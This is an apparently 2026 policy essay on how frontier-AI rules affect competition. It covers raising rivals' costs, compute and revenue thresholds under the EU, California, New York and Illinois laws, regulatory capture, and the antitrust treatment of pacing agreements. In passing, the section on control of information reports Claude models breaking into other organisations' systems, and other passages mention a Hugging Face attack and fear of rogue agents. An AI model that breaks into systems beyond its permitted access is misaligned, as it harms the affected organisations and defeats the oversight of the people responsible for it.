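A rule can increase a large company's profits even if complying costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a dominant firm can gain by raising its competitors' costs. Competitors with higher costs produce less and prices rise at once, so the dominant firm can profit even if they all stay in business. Selling below cost, the older way to drive out competitors, loses the firm money from the start and pays off only if the competitors leave. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard that excludes rivals but costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

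In their model, one dominant firm leads on price and many small firms follow, each producing until its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) equals the price. Suppose a new rule raises the small firms' marginal cost by M and the dominant firm's average cost by A. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the market price rises by kM, where k is between 0 and 1. The dominant firm gains when

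kM > A.

For example, a rule might add $2 to a small developer's cost of serving a million tokens and 10 cents to the leader's. If 30% of the small developer's added cost is passed on to the market price, the price rises by 60 cents and the leader gains 50 cents on every million tokens it sells. The leader loses only if less than 5% is passed on.

The value of k depends largely on what customers do when the price rises. If they would all go elsewhere, k is zero and the rule only costs the leader money. Under a national rule, customers can switch to a foreign developer that doesn't have to obey it. An international agency would remove much of that option, so the same rule could be worth more to the leader if it applied worldwide.

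An annual audit is a fixed cost because its price doesn't depend on how many tokens the company sells. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost doesn't make a small firm raise its price, but it can make the firm close or never start. If ten small developers each had $50 million in revenue and $6 million in profit, a $10 million annual audit would put all ten out of business. If the market leader then picked up half their customers and kept 20 percent of the revenue as profit, it would gain $50 million a year, against $10 million a year for its own audit.

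This happens whether the leader lobbied for the rule or fought it. It also doesn't prove the rule is bad. Salop and Scheffman's measure of welfare adds up the gains to customers and firms, but omits the harm a safer model might prevent, such as an attack on a hospital or power station.

### Delay, uncertainty and investors

Some of the largest costs, such as paying idle staff during a licence review, would not appear in a compliance budget. The challenger that wanted to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP has 300 employees, each costing $400,000 a year including overheads, or $10 million a month in total. An eight-week review could therefore cost it about $18 million in idle time.

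Vague rules are also harder on companies with few lawyers. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, found that the federal law OpenAI proposed in June 2026 did not define "severe risk", the term that would trigger evaluations and liability. Such gaps can last for years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

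Investors have to take these costs and risks into account. Suppose a fund can put $100 million into a start-up for a stake that has a 20 percent chance of being worth $600 million and is otherwise worthless. The stake's average value is $120 million, so the fund invests. If the start-up also needs a licence and has an 80 percent chance of getting one, the average value falls to $96 million and the fund doesn't invest. The chance of approval would have to be more than about 83 percent for the investment to be worthwhile. A start-up could therefore fail for lack of money before it applied for a licence, and the regulator's statistics wouldn't count it as a refusal.

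### Which companies the current laws cover

The main AI laws do not treat all developers alike, so they differ from the rules that an opinion piece in Townhall, a conservative American outlet, warned against in September 2026. Written after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed slowing AI development, the piece argued that making every competitor pay for audits and seek federal approval would turn today's leaders into "permanently protected incumbents".

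In the European Union, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The presumption of systemic risk starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times higher. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its stricter duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (METR, 2026). The same two tests appear in the final version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and in Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

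| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Main duties for those above every line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ FLOP | None | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | Also model evaluations, risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity |
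| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million | A public safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million | Much the same, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these laws requires a licence to train a model. Under the Illinois law, even a smaller company has some duties if it trains a model above the compute threshold. The law firm Akerman thinks the law covers perhaps a dozen companies and exempts everyone else, but that is true only of its heavier duties.

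The revenue test particularly benefits well-funded start-ups. New York's lawmakers first based the heavier duties on compute but switched to revenue in the final version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The earlier text defined a frontier model partly by a computing cost above $100 million. The challenger's planned run would cost $139 million, but the challenger has no product and therefore no revenue. It would now be exempt from the heavier duties in all three states, even if the run slightly exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

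A revenue threshold is good for competition, but revenue measures what a company can afford, not how dangerous its model is. Auditors ought to visit a start-up that has a very capable model, even if it has no sales. Compute is also a flawed measure. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports a warning from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that tests based on computing costs could catch harmless systems and miss smaller models that do real damage.

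### Just below and just above a line

A company that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and earned $499 million last year would have to publish a short report when it releases the model in Illinois, giving the release date, the languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if somebody is in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report it. A competent employee could do much of the routine paperwork in a few days.

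With $501 million in revenue, the company would also have to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and report to the state every three months on the risks from models it uses internally. It would have to register, disclose its main owners and help pay for the regulator. From 2028 it would need an outside audit every year. The fines of up to $1 million for a first violation in the Illinois and New York laws also apply only to these large developers, so a smaller one that ignores its duties would not face them.

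If the extra duties cost $10 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar in revenue, it has to earn another $50 million before it is as well off as it was below the revenue threshold. A company growing as fast as the leading developers would add that much in a few months, but a slower one might put off a large contract to stay below the threshold. It couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting into two, because the laws add together the revenue of companies under common control. For the same reason, a small laboratory owned by a large company counts as large. The test uses the previous year's revenue, and the first Illinois audit is due no earlier than 90 days after a company qualifies, so newly covered companies have some time to prepare.

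The EU's rules cover much smaller developers. At $2 per chip per hour, the $20 million training run in the first table would use about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is roughly a seventh of the American threshold but above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The EU also has no revenue test, so a company with ten employees would have the same formal duties as Google unless it won an exemption. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and it can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. That argument should be easy to make for a model of this size at the end of 2026. However, an exemption starts only when the Commission tells the company that it has accepted the argument, so the company has to comply while it waits.

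If the hospital company sold in the EU, it would face only the lighter European duties at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It might avoid even those by showing that its hospital model isn't general enough for them to apply.

France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models to relieve their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold itself. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

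American lawmakers will have the same problem later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The revenue test will then be the main protection for small developers, unless inflation and industry growth make $500 million in revenue common.

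A threshold that moves with the technology would exempt most small developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. Under this definition, models would drop out of the rules automatically once they fell further behind. The definition also accounts for abilities a model gains from reinforcement learning or from using more compute while it runs, which a measure of pre-training compute misses. The drawback is that a company can't know how its model will rank until it has paid for the training, whereas it can calculate its compute in advance.

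### Fine-tuning a larger model

Most small AI companies build on somebody else's model. New York does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on others' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, is harder to classify because the company changes the model itself.

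The European Commission treats a company that fine-tunes an existing model as a provider in its own right only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The company's duties then usually cover only its changes. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties of a provider of a systemic-risk model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

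A company that fine-tunes a model often doesn't know how much compute went into the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the company can't estimate the figure, it must use a limit of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes such a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $5.6 million in chip rental. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 10²⁵ and the start-up has no new duties. If the original developer keeps the figure secret, the limit drops to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and the start-up has to meet every requirement for systemic risk. A large developer could therefore greatly increase a small customer's costs by not publishing the figure. The Commission could fix this by requiring developers to tell customers whether their fine-tuning exceeds the limit.

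In the American states, the compute count includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. But New York defines a developer by how much computing power the company itself has used or intends to use, so someone who downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and adds one percent should be outside the law. Illinois's wording is less clear, but even if a court counted the original training run, a start-up would have only the lighter duties. An earlier New York text also covered any model made by distilling a frontier model, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. Distillation is one of the cheapest ways for a newcomer to catch up, but it can also give dangerous abilities to a model below the compute threshold.

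### Open-weight models

The publisher of an open-weight model can't recall it, watch for misuse or block a customer, and users can remove its safeguards with further training. Testing before release therefore matters more for these models than for hosted ones, which run on the developer's own servers, because no one can stop an open-weight model after its release.

But open-weight models are also among the best protections against the concentration critics fear. The start-up in the last example can download one for free, adapt it for a few million dollars and run it wherever chips are cheap. Nobody can raise the price or cut off the start-up's access. If a rule barred companies from publishing weights, every business that depends on them would have to rent a model from a frontier developer instead.

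The EU exempts publishers of open models below the systemic-risk threshold from preparing technical documentation and appointing a European representative, though they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if they make money from the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that this includes charging businesses while letting others use the model for free, and collecting users' personal data for anything other than security. The rule favours companies rich enough to give models away, such as large advertising or cloud businesses that can earn their money elsewhere. A start-up whose only product is the model loses the exemption once it charges for it.

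Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the exemption ends for everyone. Some of the duties are then poorly suited to models published online, since a developer can hardly protect a model from theft after posting it. The developer also can't see most incidents, so a duty to report them will produce fewer reports than it would for a hosted model. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred.

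In Illinois and New York, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Publishers often say that their model adds nothing to what people can already get, but under this definition they can support that claim with a textbook and not with a competitor's model that gives the same answers. This stops publishers from using each release to excuse the next, but it also means that a newcomer can be responsible for a risk that an incumbent created first. The test in *Frontier AI Regulation* is more generous because it would count only the harm a model adds.

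An agency could reduce the conflict by testing open-weight models before release at public expense, including after its own experts had tried to train the safeguards away. Most small models would pass. The publisher of a model that failed could still sell access to it through its own servers, which would lose some of the competitive benefit but keep the company in the market.

### Barriers that already exist

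Supporters of regulation often argue that compliance costs are trivial next to the price of chips, and at the frontier they are largely right. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives estimates of $50,000 for training OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites research showing that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. It reports estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for the training programmes of 2026 and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. A $10 million compliance bill would be 1 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run. A newcomer also needs data, engineers and large amounts of electricity. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States,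 even though no licensing law has kept others out.

Costs are falling, however, for developers one step behind the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that a developer could copy, for single-digit millions in 2026, a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. A $10 million compliance bill would triple the cost of a project with a $5 million training budget. The reply about chips therefore holds for a company that wants to overtake OpenAI, but not for the much larger number that want to sell something nearly as good for less. A badly placed threshold would hurt these companies, which do a good deal to hold down the leaders' prices.

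Delay is expensive even at the frontier. If the cost of matching the leaders grows 3.5 times a year, it grows by about 21 percent in eight weeks. A challenger that has to wait that long for permission to begin a $500 million run will find that catching up now costs about $606 million. The additional $106 million is more than ten times the compliance bill. (*Sovereign by necessity?* adds that the growth in frontier computing may be slowing, which would make waiting cheaper.)

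High existing barriers can also make a new one more harmful. Losing one seller hardly affects a market with a hundred, but keeping a sixth seller out of a market with five could noticeably affect prices and how carefully the others behave. A licensing rule may outlast the barrier of expensive chips, because chips get cheaper without intervention and the rule stays until somebody repeals it.

### Remedies

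Instead of jumping at $500 million in revenue, duties could increase gradually above that level. For example, a developer might pay 2 percent of its revenue above $500 million towards audits, up to $10 million. It would owe $2 million at $600 million and reach the maximum at $1 billion, so growing would never leave it worse off. Auditors charge for the work, not the client's size, so the government or larger companies would have to pay whatever the developer's share didn't cover.

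Illinois and New York have begun to share costs in a small way by charging large developers "pro rata" for their regulators' expenses. Neither law specifies whether that means per company or per dollar of revenue. If a regulator cost $6 million and oversaw a dozen developers, an equal split would charge each one $500,000, while a split by revenue would charge a developer with 0.2 percent of the group's revenue $12,000. New York also exempts its universities' academic research.

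Publicly funded testing would help small developers more, since it removes the fixed cost instead of spreading it. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with so few frontier laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry that doesn't exist yet. The danger is that developers would have to wait in a queue for testing. Under OpenAI's proposed law, a developer could release its model if the government's testers at CAISI missed a deadline. That protects a small company from an endless review, but it also means that CAISI couldn't stop untested models from being released if it were understaffed. More staff would prevent both the delays and the untested releases. A public tester could also reserve some of its time for newcomers, so that the largest companies' frequent releases didn't take up all of it.

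Governments can pay for smaller developers' chips as well as their tests. California's SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and a separate Illinois bill proposed a similar ILCompute. Public clusters address the cost of computing power, which is a larger barrier than the cost of testing, but SB 53's consortium only plans one. Few states would consider spending enough to match even one $500 million training run.

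If an audit cost $3 million and four governments accepted each other's audits, a developer that sold in all four places would need one audit instead of four and would save $9 million. The rules are already similar enough to make this practical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international rules share most of their main elements, though their deadlines for reporting incidents differ. Illinois has gone furthest in accepting another government's rules, since a developer can meet its law, including on audits, by complying with an equally strict federal law. New York would accept federal rules only for incident reports.

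Large companies also want a single standard. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a patchwork of state laws drains resources, "especially at start-ups and small companies". He is right about patchworks in general, but the three frontier laws impose their expensive duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a single standard would save OpenAI far more than it would save a start-up. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress overrides the state laws before federal testers have working methods, there will be a period with no effective rules.

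Liability would let a company release its model without permission but make it pay for any harm afterwards. A newcomer wouldn't have to wait for a review, and its investors wouldn't have to worry about a licence. But a small company can't pay for a large disaster. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and a $200,000 precaution would remove that risk. The expected harm is $1 million, so a company that could pay in full would take the precaution. A company with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $50,000 and it would save money by skipping the precaution.

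Compulsory insurance would correct this, but the insurer would want to inspect the model first and could refuse to cover it. A start-up would then need an insurer's permission instead of a regulator's, though it could try another insurer if more than one were willing to cover frontier AI. No insurer could cover the extinction scenarios that worry some supporters of an agency, and no claimants would survive to sue. Liability therefore suits harms that a company or its insurer could pay for, such as the damage from hacking a hospital, and for those harms it burdens newcomers much less than a licence requirement would.

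## How large companies can shape the rules and coordinate under them

Companies affected by AI rules will try to influence the choice of thresholds, tests and exemptions. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually gets the regulation it wants, and that this regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit.

### Why an industry can outbid the public

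Stigler treated regulation as something politicians supply to interest groups in exchange for votes, donations and other help. An industry might ask for subsidies, fixed prices, restrictions on substitute products, or limits on who may enter the market. Requiring a licence to train AI models would limit entry.

Suppose a licensing rule raised five AI companies' combined profits by $1 billion a year and cost 200 million customers $10 each, or $2 billion in total. Each company would gain $200 million, so it could justify spending $20 million on lobbying. A customer losing $10 won't spend an afternoon reading the rule. The customers could raise $200 million to oppose it by giving $1 each, but each would rather let the others pay.

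The theory has trouble explaining why governments also pass safety and pollution laws that industries fight. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, later added that politicians weigh an industry's support against the votes they lose by angering everyone else. The public has more influence when it is paying attention, as it was after the attack on Hugging Face. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how fear of rogue agents then combined with existing anger about data centres. Such attention can get a law passed, but it rarely lasts until a committee decides, three years later, what counts as an adequate test.

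AI differs from Stigler's simplest case because some of those who would lose from a licensing law are also rich and well organised. Venture capital firms and chipmakers would have billions at stake, and they can afford lobbyists.

### Asking for a rule and winning over a regulator

The term "regulatory capture" covers two processes that leave different evidence. In the one Stigler described, companies ask for a rule, and the law itself shows whom it shuts out. In the other, companies fight a rule, lose, and then gradually win over the officials who enforce it. The evidence of this appears years later, in mild inspections and uncollected fines.

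A company could also get both strict entry requirements for newcomers and easy inspections for itself. An international AI agency captured in this way would reduce competition without making anyone safer.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts something as regulatory capture only if industry influence produced an outcome that harms the public interest. This excludes good rules that a company persuaded a government to adopt and bad rules that a government wrote without industry influence.

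### What AI policy experts said in 2024

To find out how AI companies try to influence policy, Kevin Wei interviewed policy experts in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and a foundation, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei asked what regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted. He then showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of his co-authors independently sorted the answers into categories.

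| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would let China win |
| Direct lobbying | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on universities and think tanks | 10 | Paying for research centres |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting company engineers as the only real experts |
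| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Most of the experts feared that companies would face weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were skeptical. One said developers had not yet sold enough to make regulatory barriers a goal, and the other said such barriers don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

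The first of those doubts is out of date. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* puts the expected value of Anthropic's stock market listing at more than $2 trillion. The point about billion-dollar runs still holds at the frontier, but it doesn't apply to the companies one step behind. A former congressional staffer also told Wei that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law. They would then pay little extra while their competitors had to catch up, which is almost exactly the entrenchment argument.

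Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any of the main AI laws was in force. The counts show which channels experts thought were important, not how much any channel changed a law. The findings also may not apply to international institutions.

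*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture, using news articles about large international AI events rather than interviews. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. This supports the view that companies try hard to influence policy. But journalists write about the lobbying they notice, and finding a pattern in the news doesn't show that the lobbying worked.

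### The main channels of influence

#### Scarce expertise

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials often have to ask the dominant companies for technical advice, and that those companies have a stake in the answer. It lists rapid innovation, a large knowledge gap between industry and government, and concentrated resources as conditions that encourage regulatory capture, and frontier AI has all three.

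The advice can be honest and still favour the company. An engineer who has always worked with a safety team of a hundred may believe that a hundred is the minimum. The former staffer in Wei's study also said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared arguing with them to debating the military about its own statistics.

#### Staff who change sides

Cédric O, a former French minister, helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the leader of the US Senate, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

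Wei's experts disagreed about how much the movement of officials into company jobs mattered in 2024, but several expected it to grow once governments had rules to enforce, because companies would want to hire the people who had written those rules. An official who hopes for such a job may only need to avoid a reputation for being difficult, without doing any company a favour.

#### Seats on standards committees

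A law may require "adequate" testing and leave a committee to decide what that means. Serving on the committee might take half of one employee's time. That is 1.25 percent of staff time at our forty-person hospital company but 0.01 percent at a company with 5,000 employees, so the large company is much more likely to attend.

Interviewees in *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023) reported that industry had too many of the votes on the year's priorities in one EU expert group on digital services. At a meeting of another group, company representatives listened but would not answer questions. One of Wei's experts suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing down AI standards bodies.

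#### Money for research and evaluators

University researchers often need a company's computing power to study large models, which gives them a reason to choose projects the company finds useful. A company can also fund academics who already agree with it, which adds professors to its side of the debate without anyone having to change their mind.

Evaluators have a more direct conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them, because a harsh report could lose them the client. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. ChinaTalk puts the funding of CAISI, the US government's tester, at $10 million.

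#### Control of information

A regulator usually sees what the company chooses to show it. Wei's experts complained that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies disclosed little about their training data while advertising their most responsible projects.

Companies also choose how to describe their accidents. After its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, according to Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms the newsletter writer Zvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A legislator would have had trouble checking the original claim without an investigator who could examine the models.

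### How a safety agreement can become a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to fix prices or limit what they produce. AI developers that agree to slow down are limiting what they produce, whatever their reasons. In the two-country game, each side did better if both held back, and the same can be true of companies that spend billions competing for each other's customers. An agreement to slow down for safety could therefore look just like an agreement to save money by competing less.

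Suppose developers release a new model every four months, and each release lowers the price of older models by 30 percent. A million tokens that cost $10 in January cost $3.43 a year later, after three releases. If the developers agree to wait six months between releases, the same tokens cost $4.90 after a year. Customers pay 43 percent more even though the developers never discussed prices, and the developers also save the cost of a training run.

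If developers agreed to a delay and it prevented a serious accident, customers would probably think it worth the money. To judge whether a delay was justified, a regulator would want to know which danger it addressed, what work the developers would do in the meantime, and what result would end it. An agreement with no end date, or one that covered old models nobody thought dangerous, would be suspicious.

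Leading companies have a commercial reason to want their rivals covered by any agreement to slow down. If only the leaders slow down, the agreement weakens them by giving competitors a chance to catch up, but if everybody slows down, the leaders stay in front. They also have a safety reason to include rivals, because a reckless one could cause an accident.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies can be fined $100 million or more, individuals can be imprisoned for up to ten years, and victims can recover three times their losses.

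A pacing agreement could count as a restriction on output or innovation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Safety is not a reliable defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association argued that it had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because cheap engineering might produce dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers could reply that they were setting a safety standard for a product, which courts often allow. But if they justified the agreement by claiming that racing is dangerous, their argument would be rather like the engineers'.

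Any developer can already legally slow down by itself. Developers can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all, because courts protect joint lobbying even when its aim is to hurt a competitor. Once the law exists, they can each obey it.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, shows where the trouble starts. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to make developers stop when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

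- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- They agree in advance to pause together.
- They share one auditor, and all of them pause if any model fails.
- The law requires them to run the tests and pause.

The agreement and the shared auditor create most of the antitrust risk because they depend on promises between competitors. An international agency could remove that risk if governments set the pace, since the companies would have nothing to agree on among themselves, though they would still lobby the agency.

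Some of the difficulty in coordinating comes from fear of antitrust law more than from the law itself. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Lawfare has argued that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter cautious companies, and that new guidance from the authorities would help. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research projects some protection. If the partners notify the government, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. Holland & Knight considers this protection partial, and the Act was not written for agreements to do less research.

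### The exemption bill

A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would go much further. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsor the Senate version, which AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records. AIP lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version. Just Security supports the bill, arguing that fear of antitrust law is a central reason developers don't work together on these risks.

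The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) contains two exemptions. One lets companies share information and assistance on security risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft by hostile states, and the loss of human control over AI. The other lets them agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce those risks.

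Companies using the second exemption would have to describe the risk and the proposed restriction to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division beforehand, but would not have to wait for approval. The bill's best safeguard is that, if sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that all but an "insubstantial" part of their purpose was safety.

The bill's other safeguards are weaker:

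- *Price-fixing and boycotts.* The bill says that sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. It doesn't repeat this for agreements to delay. Companies that fixed prices would struggle to show that safety was their exclusive purpose, but a boycott is less clear. Leading developers might refuse to supply a competitor that would not pause, and call this a limit on the use of dangerous AI.
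- *Secrecy.* The Justice Department would have to keep the notices from the public. Customers and excluded competitors might never learn that there was an agreement to challenge. Under the existing research law, the government publishes a short notice of each project.
- *Injunctions.* Once the companies had proved their purpose, the government could get a court to stop the agreement only by showing that it would probably increase security risks overall. Higher prices would not be enough.
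- *Duration.* The bill sets no time limit on an agreement.

The gap on price-fixing may come from earlier drafting, since an amendment the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June also applied its ban on price-fixing to only one part of the exemption. Congress could close the gap by adding a few words.

### The dispute of September 2026

By the end of July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Altman had told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

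On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei went further and wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build its own successors. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
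3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver to discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development.

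Altman agreed that developers needed to pace their frontier work, and promised to give evaluators the same access. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan.

The sharpest reply came the next day from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser and now chairs the president's council on science and technology. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, saying they had a "duopoly on frontier intelligence" and needed nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel, to replace product liability with government approval, and to have friendly evaluators police competitors who were not even at the frontier.

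#### Permission to slow down

Sacks is right that each company can lawfully slow down by itself, and Anthropic has since done so. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A company with a large lead can delay training with less risk of being overtaken than one in a close race.

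But Sacks also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it". Antitrust law is an obstacle to that agreement because two competitors would be agreeing to withhold a product. He can't consistently recommend the agreement and say that the companies are only pretending to have a legal problem.

#### The cartel charge

Sacks has a stronger case here, because a waiver that let the leading companies negotiate limits on progress would give them a power that competitors almost never have. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative, Amodei says he prefers regulation that covers every American frontier company, because it would bind those unwilling to cooperate. This makes sense for safety, and it would also keep a rival from catching up while Anthropic waited. Limits set by a public regulator would be less worrying than limits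 the companies set in private.

#### Liability

Amodei answered the liability charge in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In the passages Zvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that states should be free in most areas to go further than federal law.

Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched this. According to Zvi, a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

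#### The evaluators

Sacks called METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, "intertwined with Anthropic’s investors and staff". The American Conservative says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. She is Dario Amodei's sister.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but Sacks was complaining about donors and personal ties, not company money. Those connections don't show that METR has softened a finding, and its best-known report embarrassed Anthropic's main rival. But people who distrust METR could say that it had a reason to be harsh on that rival. In many professions, a reviewer with such close ties to one competitor would be expected to step aside. If an AI agency relied on a single evaluator, every finding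 would be open to this objection.

Evaluators' limited access may be a more immediate problem than their friendship with the companies. Zvi reports that the companies have given evaluators some access, but less than the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### What a company's motive can prove

President Trump responded to the September essay by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler would answer that they seek regulation that they expect to survive but that their competitors may not. This motive is plausible, but we can't infer from it whether the danger is real.

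When a company asks for a rule that would increase its profits, the request is weak evidence that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, and not evidence that it is safe. Suppose someone puts the chance of serious danger at 30 percent, and the company would make this request 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 70 percent of the time if it were not. The request should then raise the estimate only to about 36 percent. If the rule would hurt the company, the figures might be 50 and 10 percent, and the request would raise the estimate to 68 percent.

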